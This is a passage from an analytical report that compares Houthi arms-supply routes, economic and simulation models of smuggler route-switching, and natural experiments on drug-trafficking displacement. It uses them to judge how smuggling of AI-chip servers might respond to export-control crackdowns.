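| July 23, 2025 | Aden, containers from Shanghai bound for Hodeidah | Thermal camera, sensor connectors, carbon-fibre fabric | UN Panel of Experts on Yemen |
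| Autumn 2025 | Off Lahj, west of Aden, small dhow | Drone parts | The Maritime Executive |

### The 750-ton dhow

The largest documented Iranian shipment was aboard the dhow Al Sharwa. The National Resistance Forces (NRF), a Yemeni faction loyal to the recognised government and coordinating with the United Arab Emirates, intercepted it on its way from Djibouti to Salif. The Panel and the Century Foundation date the interception to June 2025, but the NRF announced it in July and many accounts call it the July seizure.

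The cargo included at least six Ghadir anti-ship cruise missiles and more than 50 seeker heads, which steer a missile to its target. It also included dozens of parts for an anti-aircraft missile, more than 100 drone engines, rifle parts, and 800 bags of nitrogen fertiliser for making propellant. The Panel also reported manuals in Farsi. Iran had unveiled one of the weapons, an anti-drone interceptor, only months earlier, so the shipment cannot have been old stock.

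The NRF then published a report based on the crew's statements. The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Arms Shipment Routes to Houthis Revealed by Large Seizure* (2025) summarises it. Four of the crew appear to have been Houthi affiliates who had trained with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They described three routes. Commercial ships sailed from the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas to Salif, usually carrying dangerous cargo such as unstable rocket fuel. A mother ship anchored off Somalia passed other loads to Yemeni fishing boats. Front companies sent goods through normal commercial channels to Djibouti, where local dhows collected them.

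The NRF was holding these men prisoner and fighting the group they worked for, so their statements need independent support. They have some, because the Century Foundation tracked Iranian cargo ships to Houthi ports and the dhow had come from Djibouti. The men are not reported to have mentioned the road from Oman, but sailors may not know about it. Captured smugglers can describe only the part of the trade they worked in, and most are caught on routes that somebody was already watching.

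The mother ship may have been the Behshad, an Iranian vessel stationed in the lower Red Sea from 2021 until it moved to the Gulf of Aden in January 2024. The Maritime Executive presumes it moved because its operators feared a mine attack like the one that had damaged its predecessor. The Century Foundation instead mentions an alleged American cyberattack that disabled it. The cargo ships that used to linger near the Behshad shifted to waters off northern Somalia but otherwise kept to their pattern. This is the closest match to the route-switching model in the Yemeni record, though the flow moved only a fairly short distance along the same sea lane.

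Those cargo ships used to continue through the Suez Canal to Latakia in Syria and then to Antwerp or Valencia, the same circuit as the container ships suspected of supplying Hezbollah. If they were delivering weapons to both Yemen and Syria, which nobody has proved, the end of the Syrian stop could also have changed the economics of supplying Yemen.

NRF officials, citing the crew, said that the dhow had made the same journey 12 times in the previous 18 months. Capture on the thirteenth trip suggests a risk of about 8% a trip. But this is only one boat, and if the risk was the same each time, any value from about 0.2% to 26% is statistically compatible with its history. The calculation also leaves out boats that were never caught, which makes the risk look higher than it is.

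### How seizures distort the picture

The number of seizures on a route depends on how much traffic it carries and the chance of catching each load. Suppose smugglers send 100 loads a year, 60 by sea and 40 by land. Patrols catch 10% of the sea loads, and border guards catch 2% of the land loads. On average, that would produce 6 seizures at sea and 0.8 on land each year, so 88% of seizures (6 ÷ 6.8) would be at sea even though only 60% of loads go that way. In about 45% of years, border guards would catch nothing, and the land route would be missing from the record.

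If the smugglers then move 30 loads from sea to land and both catch rates stay the same, expected seizures are 3 at sea and 1.4 on land. The sea still accounts for 68% of seizures, although 70% of the loads now go by land. Total seizures drop by 35%, which a government might present as a fall in smuggling, even though the same 100 loads set out and slightly more arrive.

An analyst could just as easily report a shift to land that never happened. If the smugglers change nothing but the border guards raise their catch rate to 10%, land's share of seizures jumps from 12% to 40%. Dividing each route's seizures by its catch rate would correct these errors, but nobody knows the real rates for Yemen or, as later evidence will show, for smuggled chips.

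Seizures at Aden rose in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that more military goods were being smuggled. American and Israeli air strikes had damaged Hodeidah, so shipping companies began sending vessels to Aden, where officials of the recognised government inspect the cargo. In the first half of 2025, 265 ships called there, up from 187 a year earlier, and the cargo they carried rose by 38%. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) notes that the Panel attributed the rise in seizures mostly to the port closures. Some senders had not even tried to hide the military goods in the diverted containers, because they had expected the Houthis to unload them. Part of this traffic must have existed before the strikes, when no customs officials hostile to the Houthis were there to record it.

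Politics also affects the chance of being caught. The Century Foundation found that American-led patrols concentrate on boats leaving Iranian ports. Western diplomats hesitate to press Oman about its border because they need Omani mediators to talk to the Houthis and Iran. As a result, the record contains more sea seizures and fewer land seizures than it otherwise would.

Missile motors are the clearest example of smuggled cargo that seizures miss. The Israeli government counted 101 ballistic missiles fired at Israel from Houthi areas between September 2024 and early July 2025. The Houthis still depend on Iran for the motors, which are large and heavy. Navies and Yemeni forces have captured five motors in the whole war, all in one shipment in January 2024, and none was for a longer-range solid-fuel missile. Weapons experts suspect that at least some motors arrived by container ship but cannot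 prove it. A route map based on seizures would not show how some of the most important weapons in the war reached Yemen.

### Parts from ordinary suppliers

The Houthis increasingly build their weapons in Yemen, and this has changed what they import. According to the Century Foundation, components and raw materials made up about 35% of recorded seizures by 2020. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the items seized were materials for making weapons. Of the items documented between 2021 and 2025, 35% originated in China and 21% in Iran. The diversion of ships to Aden probably inflates the recent figures, because many of the containers customs officers search there come from China. The diversion cannot explain the whole trend, which began years earlier.

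According to a United Nations meeting record from June 2026, the US delegate cited the UN's inspection service for Yemen-bound ships and said that more than 70% of the restricted dual-use items seized between January 2025 and April 2026 came from China. This figure is higher than the 35% but does not contradict it, because the count leaves out finished weapons.

One procurement case began with a seizure of drone parts at Aden in 2023. Businessmen who lost goods in the same raid said a front company had ordered the parts from several Chinese manufacturers and shipped them as commercial electronics among legitimate cargo. In June 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Ali al-Wazir, a procurement agent with businesses in China. In another case, the Panel examined a container of school supplies that belonged to about 50 companies. Alongside 592 declared cartons, it held three undeclared ones containing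 equipment that could help the Houthis find and attack ships. The trader who received the container said his shipping office could not verify the packages or their senders.

Many of the parts have everyday uses. Khabar Agency's *UN Panel of Experts report* (2026), an Arabic summary by a Yemeni outlet hostile to the Houthis, lists electric motors, batteries, sensors and a type of flight controller that civilian drones also use. Customs codes often do not distinguish such products by their technical properties. The Panel compared Yemen's recorded imports in 2014 and 2024 and concluded that a change in import patterns can indicate a risk but cannot prove military use.

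The Houthis still get more advanced weapons from Iran. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, by Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons in the field, draws on more than 800 missile and drone components from Red Sea seizures and finds a continuing Iranian supply. The National (2026) reports that the parts belonged to at least ten types of missile. The dhow and container channels for Iranian missiles and Chinese drone parts overlap. In October 2026, Conflict Armament Research identified seven components of an Iranian-designed ballistic missile among goods seized at Aden, and the shipping papers listed a Chinese supplier (EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026)).

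This commercial trade is the part of the Iranian record most like the diversion of AI servers, which also starts with lawful sales and moves as ordinary freight. In both trades, a buyer under pressure can order through a different company and keep the same shipping route.

Two differences matter for a forecast. Houthi buyers can replace one maker of small engines or batteries with another, while a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's chips depends on a single designer, which should make chip buyers easier to cut off. But goods for the Houthis often have to pass their enemies near the end of the journey, which is how most of the known cases came to light. Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce American export law, so the last leg of a chip's journey is unlikely to produce a comparable record.

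### After the strikes and the big seizures

In spring 2025 an American-led air campaign hit Houthi targets more than 800 times in two months. The Panel cited US estimates of a sharp drop in ballistic missile launches, but military experts from several countries told its members that the campaign had a limited effect on Houthi capabilities. Confidential sources said the loss of stored weapons hurt the Houthis most, but they still knew how to build new ones. In early July, two months after a truce with the United States, the Houthis sank two merchant ships.

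Supply also continued after the 750-ton seizure. Long War Journal reports that in August 2025 anti-Houthi forces caught smugglers with port cranes for Hodeidah, so the Houthis seem to have been repairing a damaged route as well as using others. The small dhow with drone parts followed in the autumn. Abo Alasrar, an analyst writing for the Stimson Center in Washington, counts 58 containers seized at Aden in October, with about 2,500 tons of equipment for making drones, more than three times the weight of the 750-ton seizure.

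To avoid relying on seizures, the Century Foundation used other evidence of activity, such as satellite images and night-time lights, at four places on the supply routes. It found that when one route came under pressure, activity at another increased. The inflow of goods rose steeply after a truce in 2022, peaked in 2023, and then fell somewhat but remained historically high. The main increase therefore followed a relaxation of controls, much as Iraqi oil trucks later gave smugglers new cover in Syria. However, this kind of evidence cannot identify a cargo. The researchers spent a long time studying suspicious ship-to-ship transfers off eastern Yemen before concluding that the boats were smuggling fuel.

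The 2026 war put more pressure on the supply line, because Bandar Abbas, where much of it starts, came under bombardment. In late March the analyst Abo Alasrar argued that the Houthis could not keep up a missile campaign. Government forces had just made their third interception in under 20 days, and the vessel carried only copper wire and medicines, which Abo Alasrar took as a sign of shortage. One harmless cargo is weak evidence of a shortage, since the shipments that got through might have been very different.

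The Houthis did not seem exhausted in the following months. By August, members of the Security Council were condemning an escalating wave of attacks on Saudi Arabia and shipping (Arab News' *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, Red Sea risk regional war* (2026)). The weapons used included ballistic missiles, according to a United Nations meeting record. In September the Houthis advanced rapidly and took control of the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, as Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026) reports. Still, a ground offensive needs men more than missiles, as Abo Alasrar had pointed out, and the missiles could have come from stocks built up before the war.

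Abo Alasrar also predicted that pressure on the sea route from Iran would push the trade towards Oman and the Horn of Africa, where it is harder to catch. The first sign of such a shift would be a fall in seizures, but a successful blockade would also cause one.

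## How mathematical models predict a change of route

The forecast that pressure at sea would push Yemen's arms trade towards Oman assumes that smugglers compare the routes they know and take the most profitable one. Economists and military researchers have built mathematical models on this assumption since at least the 1980s, mostly to study cocaine smuggling. The models explain well why smuggling tends to move before it stops, but they predict much less well where it will go.

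### A smuggler with two routes

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for K dollars, spends another c dollars on using a particular route, and sells the server for R dollars if it arrives. Officials seize it on the way with probability p, and the smuggler then loses everything spent on it. The average profit per server is

(1 − p)R − K − c

In a hypothetical case, a server costs the smuggler $300,000 (K) and brings in $450,000 if it is delivered (R). Route A has no extra cost. Route B needs more middlemen, who charge $10,000 a server, and officials seize 8% of the servers sent along it. Route B therefore earns an average of 0.92 × $450,000 − $310,000, or $104,000 a server. Route A earns an average of $150,000 − $450,000 × p, where p is the risk of seizure on A. At a risk of 5%, that is $127,500, so the smuggler uses A. If the risk on A rises above about 10.2%, B earns more and the smuggler switches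 to it.

Ending the trade takes far more pressure than shifting it to another route. Route A remains profitable until its risk reaches 33.3%, and B until its risk reaches 31.1%. If a crackdown raises the risk on A from 5% to 20%, a smuggler who stays there sees profits fall from $127,500 to $60,000, but one who moves to B still makes $104,000. The smuggler who moves ships as many servers as before, and 92 in 100 arrive instead of 95. To end the trade, the authorities would have to make A, B and any other route the smuggler could use unprofitable at the same time.

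The purchase price doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because the smuggler pays it either way. The smuggler moves once the difference in risk exceeds a threshold equal to the difference in cost divided by the resale price. Here that threshold is only 2.2 percentage points. The decision to quit depends on the whole margin between the purchase price and the resale price.

When margins are thin, a crackdown can reduce smuggling instead of only moving it to another route. If the resale price fell to $330,000, A would stop being profitable at a risk of 9.1%, and B would already lose $6,400 a server, so the same crackdown on A would end the trade. For older chips, the price could fall this way if Beijing released the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. A successful crackdown can also restore some of the remaining smugglers' profit by making chips scarcer. If a closure pushed the price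 up to $500,000, A would stay profitable up to a risk of 40%.

### Fines, prison and a lost supplier

If the smuggler pays a fine F after each seizure, the average profit falls by another p × F. With a fine of $450,000, route A becomes unprofitable at a seizure risk of 16.7% instead of 33.3%. The smuggler also leaves A at a slightly lower risk, 9.1%, because each percentage point of risk now costs twice as much.

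The expected cost of prison does not depend on the chance of seizure, because prosecutors can bring charges long after the servers have arrived. Prison also punishes the broker rather than each server, so its cost is spread across all the servers he moves. Suppose a broker moves 300 servers, has a 10% chance of going to prison, and would pay $20 million to avoid it. The expected cost is $2 million, or about $6,700 a server, which barely changes the result. For a broker who moves only three servers, the same risk costs about $667,000 a server, more than four times the margin. Prison should therefore deter small operators more than large ones, unless the length of the sentence or the chance of conviction grows with the amount smuggled.

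After a seizure, a distributor may also refuse to sell to the smuggler again. If that relationship would have brought in another $1 million of profit, route A becomes unprofitable at a seizure risk of 10.3%, only 1.6 points above the risk at which the smuggler would move to B, which leaves very little room for displacement. If both routes start with the same distributor, its refusal closes both. But the $1 million consists of future smuggling profits, so a smuggler who is about to retire, or who can easily find another distributor, would lose little.

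| Case | Risk on A at which the smuggler moves to B | Risk at which A stops paying | Risk at which B stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10.2% | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Resale price of $330,000 | Does not move | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Resale price of $500,000 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Fine of $450,000 after a seizure | 9.1% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Prison risk spread over 300 servers | 10.2% | 31.9% | 29.6% |
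| Loss of a supplier worth $1 million | 8.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |

All these figures are for a smuggler who cares only about average profit. A cautious smuggler, or one who could not afford to lose a $300,000 server, would quit sooner.

### Games between smugglers and inspectors

In the example, the authorities' choices are fixed in advance. Network interdiction models treat the authorities as a second player, who must decide where to use limited resources. The network consists of places joined by links, such as roads, flights or sales between companies.

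*Deterministic network interdiction* (Wood, 1993) models an enemy who tries to move as much as possible through a network while an interdictor cuts links to minimize that amount. In *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002), the enemy takes the shortest path instead, and the interdictor spends a budget on destroying or lengthening links. Since "length" can stand for money or risk, this version is close to the route-switching model. The economist Melissa Dell later used a shortest-path model to study crackdowns on Mexican drug routes.

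The defender's budget matters because a control on one route can raise the smuggler's cost only to that of the next cheapest route. For example, if three separate routes cost $10,000, $12,000 and $15,000 per server, a control that adds $4,000 to the cheapest raises the smuggler's cost by only $2,000, because the smuggler switches to the second. Adding the same control to the second route brings the total increase to $4,000, and adding it to the third has no further effect. But if all three routes share a link, a single control there raises the cost by the full $4,000. In the chip trade, the links that many routes share are the original sale of the server and its entry into China, and the United States has authority only over the sale.

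In these two models the smuggler chooses a path knowing what the interdictor has done. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied the case where each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The interdictor places an inspection point on one link, and an evader who crosses that link has a known chance of being detected. They had in mind patrols looking for drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

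Such a game leads both sides to mixed strategies, meaning that they choose routes at random with set odds. Suppose inspectors can watch only one of two routes, and that they detect 50% of the smugglers who pass them on route A but only 25% on route B. If they always watched the same route, every smuggler would take the other and get through. Their best plan is to watch A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, without a pattern. The chance of detection is then one in six on either route, so the smuggler gains nothing by preferring one. The smuggler's best strategy is to take A a third of the time and B the rest, so that the inspectors gain nothing by changing their odds. In a large network the number of possible paths can grow exponentially, but Washburn and Wood showed that standard network methods find the best strategies without listing every path.

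A forecaster can use this model to predict what share of traffic each route will carry over many shipments, but not which route the next shipment will take. Continued traffic on a watched route is not evidence against the model. Iran's use of several routes to Yemen would fit the model, but it also has a simpler explanation, which is that missile motors and small electronics need different kinds of transport. For chips, the model suits surprise checks on data centres better than the closure of a country, because governments publish licence rules and everyone can respond to them.

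### RAND's eleven cocaine routes

In the mid-1980s the US Congress considered giving the armed forces the main responsibility for stopping drugs from entering the country. The Pentagon asked RAND, a research organisation, what a larger military role would achieve. Reuter, Crawford and Cave (1988), in *Sealing the Borders*, found that earlier studies had mostly assumed that smugglers would not adapt. They built a simulation called SOAR (Simulation of Adaptive Response) in which smugglers change routes.

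SOAR simulated cocaine smugglers who could use five air routes, five sea routes and one expensive land route. The land route stood for methods that the military could do little about, such as smuggling through official ports of entry or across remote parts of the Mexican border. At the start, the chance of seizure was 20% by air, 23% by sea and 10% by land. The smugglers sent about 500 shipments a year, each of 250 kg. Before each shipment, the program estimated the risk on every route from past shipments, giving more weight to recent ones. It then chose a route at random, favoring those that looked safer. Occasional shipments on routes that looked risky let the smugglers find out whether those routes had become safer.

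Risk raised the smugglers' costs mainly through lost drugs and crews' pay. Reuter and colleagues assumed that pay for danger rose with the square of the perceived risk, so a flight crew that wanted $192,000 at a 20% risk would want $1.2 million at 50%. They then raised the risk to 50% on more and more routes. In some runs the extra patrols stayed on the same routes, and in others they moved unpredictably. They also ran calculations in which higher costs could raise prices and reduce demand.

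| Routes with a 50% seizure risk | Rise in smugglers' costs | Tonnes seized, with deliveries held constant | Share of deliveries by land | Tonnes delivered, with demand responding to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5 | 8% | 127.8 |
| One, fixed | 1.3% | 33.5 | 8% | 127.0 |
| One, moving | 3.6% | 35.1 | 8% | 125.8 |
| Two, fixed | 2.3% | 34.7 | 9% | 126.4 |
| Two, moving | 12% | 41.5 | 12% | 121.5 |
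| Three, moving | 20% | 47.8 | 13% | 117.2 |
| Five, moving | 38% | 58.3 | 19% | 109.1 |
| Ten | 70% | 78.2 | 28% | 95.2 |

Extra pressure on one fixed route achieved almost nothing. Moving patrols did more, because smugglers could no longer use past experience to predict where the danger was. Even with ten of the eleven routes at 50%, deliveries fell by only about a quarter. In the same calculation, seizures rose by 79%, from 32.5 to 58.3 tonnes, so an agency that judged itself by seizures would have greatly overestimated its success.

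The effect on cocaine consumption was small because most of the drug's street price is added after it enters the United States. Reuter and colleagues therefore assumed that a 10% rise in the import price would raise the retail price by only 2%. A smuggled server does not pass through a long chain of street dealers, so its final buyer should bear almost all of any increase in smuggling costs. The marijuana results are another reason not to generalise from cocaine. Marijuana cost only $10 a kilogram at the source, compared with $7,500 for cocaine, so crews' pay mattered much more than lost goods, and a 50% risk on ten routes cut marijuana imports by 60%. RAND's finding about a single closed route may well apply to chips, but its pessimism about cutting total supply may not.

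The check of SOAR against data was weak. Its starting case produced a seizure rate of 18%, close to official estimates, but the modellers had chosen similar rates as inputs. Many other inputs were informed guesses. Crawford and Reuter (1988) explain in *Simulation of Adaptive Response* that they kept the routes generic because they had no data for individual ones, so the model could not predict which place traffic would move to. Even the national totals were doubtful. Official estimates put cocaine imports in 1985 at 111 to 153 tonnes, but a later official report put consumption that year at 72 tonnes.

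SOAR also fit recent market data poorly. In the simulation, more interdiction always raises smugglers' costs, but between 1981 and 1985 annual US cocaine seizures rose from 1.7 to 25 tonnes while the wholesale price fell from about $60,000 to $40,000 a kilogram. Reuter and colleagues suggested that smugglers had become better at their work. In a companion RAND study, *The Interdictor's Lot* (1988), Cave and Reuter modelled a market in which experience lowers smugglers' costs, so prices can fall even as seizures rise. Reuter and colleagues presented this model as an illustration because it rested on too many untestable assumptions. If smugglers do improve with experience, a long series of moderate closures could leave a few very capable chip brokers in business.

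Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993), in *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, returned to SOAR and gave three reasons why simple estimates exaggerate the effect of interdiction. Smugglers can fall back on carrying small loads overland. Their costs do not rise linearly as the authorities put pressure on more routes. Some of their costs, such as fuel, do not depend on interdiction. They concluded that more interdiction would greatly reduce US cocaine consumption only in exceptional circumstances, but they called the model an initial effort.

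Suppose the smuggler in the server example also has a backstop, Route C, which costs $60,000 extra but has a seizure risk of only 2%. The average profit on Route C is $81,000 a server, so the smuggler can always make at least that much, however dangerous A and B become. A forecast that leaves out C will wrongly predict that the trade ends once A and B become unprofitable.

### NarcoLogic and the map of Central America

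*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) presents NarcoLogic, a model that places trafficking routes on a map, unlike SOAR, whose routes had no location. NarcoLogic covers six countries from Guatemala to Panama and runs in monthly steps to 2014. It places possible trafficking sites where the land seems suitable, such as in remote forest or near a border, and connects them in a randomly generated network.

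The model has three kinds of decision-makers. Two large trafficking organisations decide which sites to use. Local transporters at each site buy cocaine and divide it among buyers farther along, weighing price against the risk of seizure. One interdiction force watches the links where it expects the most success, based at first on what it knows of the terrain and then also on its seizures. An organisation opens new sites when its losses exceed what it will tolerate, and drops the riskiest sites when losses are low, which concentrates the trade again.

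A long direct trip north earns more, because fewer middlemen share the profit, but it gives the interdiction force a better chance of seizing the load. In the simulation, traffickers began with direct trips to the northern countries. As seizures increased, they switched to shorter, less profitable stages, and the trade spread south, as the real trade had.

Magliocca and colleagues compared the model's results with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, in which US agencies record estimated drug shipments. They first used a search algorithm to tune the model to the records of five provinces and one country, Costa Rica. The simulated volumes broadly matched the recorded ones in seven of the eight areas they examined, but not in the Petén region of Guatemala. The timing of the simulated and recorded flows correlated significantly in five areas. Two of those five, Colón in Honduras and Atlántico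 Sur in Nicaragua, are not listed among the areas used for tuning, so they are the most convincing part of the test.

The researchers also removed the two large organisations and let local transporters decide everything. This version was much less accurate. It predicted no traffic in some remote areas that the real trade had used, because no local transporter could see that a distant detour would be profitable. If independent brokers run most of the chip trade, it may spread to unfamiliar countries more slowly than the cocaine trade did. If a few large buyers in China coordinate the brokers, NarcoLogic's full version is the better model.

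When Magliocca and colleagues gave the interdiction force in their model more capacity, it seized more cocaine, but the number of active sites did not fall. They concluded that interdiction itself spreads the trade. The model supports this conclusion about where traffickers go, but it is a poor test of whether interdiction reduces the total supply, because the amount of cocaine entering the network was an input that rose over time in line with the database. Evidence on supply has to come from other sources. For example, *The Drug War's Waterbed Effect* (Miron, 2026) quotes the US drug agency's assessment that military strikes on suspected drug boats had changed traffickers' vessels and routes without affecting cocaine's US supply or price.

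Matching the years before 2014 is also easier than forecasting, because the modellers already knew which region the trade had moved to when they drew the map. The database is biased because agencies record more shipments in places where they search harder.

### What a forecaster would have to know

To apply these models when a chip route closes, a forecaster would need a list of the possible routes, with the cost and seizure risk of each before and after the closure. The forecaster would also need the chips' buying and selling prices, the penalties, and a rough estimate of how fast smugglers learn.

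The risks are the hardest to estimate. In the server example, the smuggler leaves route A for route B once the risk on A exceeds the risk on B by 2.2 percentage points. If the forecaster knew only that the risk on B was between 2% and 20%, the risk on A at which the smuggler leaves could be anywhere from 4.2% to 22.2%. Real estimates can be even vaguer. The history of the dhow caught with 750 tons of weapons for Yemen was consistent with any risk from 0.2% to 26% a trip.

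A model also cannot predict a shift to a route that is missing from its list. SOAR's list always has eleven routes, and NarcoLogic fixes its sites and links at the start. A list drawn up in December 2024 would have left out the Iraqi oil convoys through al-Tanf. A complete list is even harder to make for chips, because a new route may need little more than a newly registered company and a willing distributor.

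Smugglers may also take a long time to notice that a route has changed. If the seizure risk on route A rises to 20%, a smuggler who sends one shipment a month has a 51% chance of seeing no seizure in the first three months, which is as long as the H20 ban lasted. SOAR avoids this delay by letting all smugglers share their experience, though Reuter and colleagues admitted that this might make them adapt too quickly. NarcoLogic models learning separately at each site. At its standard settings, it calculates perceived risk as (s + 2) ÷ (n + 2.5), where s is the number of seizures and n the number of months observed. An untried link starts with a perceived risk of 80%, which falls to 16% after ten months without a seizure. Forecasts of timing therefore depend heavily on how a model assumes smugglers learn. Smugglers can read a new licence rule the day it appears, but they still have to find out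 how strictly officials enforce it.

The profit formula fits Iran badly because Iran does not sell rockets to Hezbollah for profit. A state sponsor with a fixed budget might try to deliver as many weapons as possible. With the costs in the server example, such a sponsor would switch from route A to route B when the risk on A passed 11.0%, almost the same point as for the commercial smuggler. But it would have no reason to stop smuggling at 33.3%, or at 60%, as long as some weapons arrived and it could bear the expense. Iran's persistence after heavy losses is therefore little evidence that chip smugglers would accept similar losses. Its choice of routes is more relevant, although the formula leaves out diplomatic consequences.

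Finally, each of these models assumes that the goods must reach the user. A Chinese company that can rent the same chips abroad will not pay much more than the rental price for smuggled ones. R can therefore fall far enough to make every smuggling route unprofitable, even if the risk of seizure stays the same.

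## Natural experiments on drug routes, crime prevention and sanctioned goods

A case history shows what smugglers did after a closure, but not what they would have done without it. More weapons might have reached Yemen through Oman even if no navy had patrolled the sea. In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control put pressure on some places or goods but not on other, similar ones. Researchers can then estimate the effect of the pressure by comparing the two groups. Economists have found natural experiments in Mexican elections, air patrols over the Amazon and the sanctions on Russia.

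### Close elections in Mexico

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) is the closest existing test of whether a model can forecast displacement. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón, of the National Action Party (PAN), began sending troops against Mexico's drug traffickers. Mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely than others to ask the federal government for help. Simply comparing municipalities with and without PAN mayors would be misleading, because governments crack down where they already have trouble or expect it.

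Dell therefore compared the 152 municipalities where the PAN had won or lost by five percentage points or less in the elections of 2007 and 2008. The party won 70 of them. The municipalities it won did not differ significantly from those it lost on any of 25 characteristics, such as income, population density and distance from the United States, so chance probably decided who won. After the new mayors took office, municipalities with a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants than the others. Most of the victims were traffickers. Dell concluded that crackdowns had weakened the gangs in control and that rivals were trying to take their territory.

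She then used a model to predict where the drugs would go instead. In the model, each municipality known to produce marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine sends one unit of drugs by the shortest road route to a US border crossing or a major port. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor takes office, the model treats that municipality as impassable and recalculates the routes. Because mayors took office at different times, a distant municipality could gain or lose a predicted route even though its own politics had not changed.

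Dell checked these predictions against monthly records of drug seizures, which she had not used to draw the routes. In municipalities that gained a predicted route, the chance of a seizure in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of the drugs seized rose by about 18%.

Seizures can also rise because police search harder, which is one of the problems with the Yemeni record. Dell tested for this with cocaine, which enters Mexico from abroad and mostly travels on other roads. If police had searched more wherever the model predicted a new route, they should have found more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures hardly changed. The result was similar when Dell excluded the municipalities next to a narrow PAN victory, where federal troops might also have been active. In 1,000 trials with randomly placed crackdowns, the model almost never produced a significant result.

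She also tried a simpler rule, that traffic moves to the municipalities bordering a crackdown, but it did not significantly predict either seizures or violence. Using the road network therefore improved the predictions, and a chip forecast would similarly need to predict better than a rule that just names the largest hub still open.

The advantage is an average over 1,869 municipalities and would be of little use for monitoring any one of them, because even those with a new predicted route had no seizures in about 93% of months. When Dell added the elections of 2009 and 2010, the basic model's predictions no longer had a statistically significant link to the value of seizures. The fit improved once she estimated how costly and lasting the crackdowns were and applied the estimates to every municipality with a PAN mayor.

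The model predicted violence less well. In municipalities with a new predicted route, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%, but the basic model did not significantly predict the homicide rate. A version in which traffickers avoid crowded border crossings did predict it, with a rise of about 2 killings per 100,000 inhabitants. Dell roughly estimated that crackdowns caused about 30 times as much violence where they took place as they caused elsewhere by diverting traffic.

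In another version of Dell's model, a single planner chose the routes for each large trafficking organisation. This predicted seizures less well than letting each producing area's trafficker decide alone. NarcoLogic, the Central American model, instead lost accuracy without its large organisations. The results may differ because Dell's independent traffickers can see the whole road to the border, while NarcoLogic's local transporters see only the next stage. For chips, the size of the smuggling organisation may matter less than whether someone in it knows the full chain from distributor to Chinese buyer.

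Police can also use the model to choose where to work. If the government tripled the cost of using the best 25 stretches of road, traffickers' total costs would rise by a predicted 17%. These were not the 25 busiest stretches, because some busy roads have good detours.

Dell could not estimate what share of the drugs moved to other roads, since nobody knew how much each road had carried before or what share the police caught. She thought a large, lasting fall in supply was unlikely. Her test therefore supports forecasts of where smuggling will move, but doesn't establish how much of it will continue. Repeating the test for chips would be hard, because there have been only a handful of closures and no public map shows the relationships between companies that serve as routes.

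### Drug flights from Peru and river traffic in Brazil

In the early 1990s Peru was the world's largest grower of coca, and small planes carried half-processed coca to Colombia, where traffickers refined it into cocaine. In 1995 the Peruvian air force, using American radar and intelligence, began regularly forcing or shooting down suspected drug planes. By US government estimates, the area under coca in Peru fell from about 115,000 hectares in 1995 to about 34,000 in 2000. In Colombia it rose from about 51,000 to about 136,000, so the total for the two countries barely changed. The United States suspended its support in April 2001, after a Peruvian fighter shot down a plane carrying American missionaries and killed a woman and her baby.

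These figures look like almost complete displacement, but the air campaign was not the only pressure on Peruvian growers. A fungus had damaged their crops, and in 1995 the Colombian authorities arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel, a major buyer. Dell mentions descriptive evidence that eradication in Peru and Bolivia pushed coca into Colombia, and that cultivation expanded again in Peru and Bolivia after large-scale eradication in Colombia in the 2000s. No comparable country was free of all these pressures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the air campaign from the rest.

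Researchers also disagreed about whether interdiction near the source had raised US cocaine prices. Crane, Rivolo and Comfort argued that it had in a 1997 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They looked for price rises above a smooth downward trend and linked them to major operations. In 1999 a committee of the US National Research Council rejected the study as a basis for policy, partly because nobody could know that prices would otherwise have followed that trend.

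A later campaign in Brazil to force or shoot down suspected drug planes provides a better comparison. *Landing on Water* (Pereira, Pucci and Soares, 2024) found that traffickers shifted from air to river routes, and that violence rose in Amazon municipalities on the rivers that lead from the cocaine-producing countries. Violence there also became more closely tied to the amount of cocaine produced, as expected if more cocaine was passing through. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the policy had no significant effect on local income or on deaths from common diseases, suicide or traffic accidents, so a general decline in living conditions is an unlikely explanation for the violence.

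The Brazilian evidence for displacement is indirect because it comes from data on killings rather than counts of cocaine on boats. Still, it supports the view that traffickers switched from planes to boats, which a forecaster working from a list of airstrips would have missed.

### When crime does not simply move

Crime prevention research has found much less displacement than the Peruvian figures suggest. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or method. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, while in 27% crime also fell beyond the target of the measure, which criminologists call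 a diffusion of benefits. One explanation for this diffusion is that offenders do not know exactly where the extra risk ends.

These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. In thirteen of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the fall in crime in the protected area with the changes around it. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the fall in the protected area.

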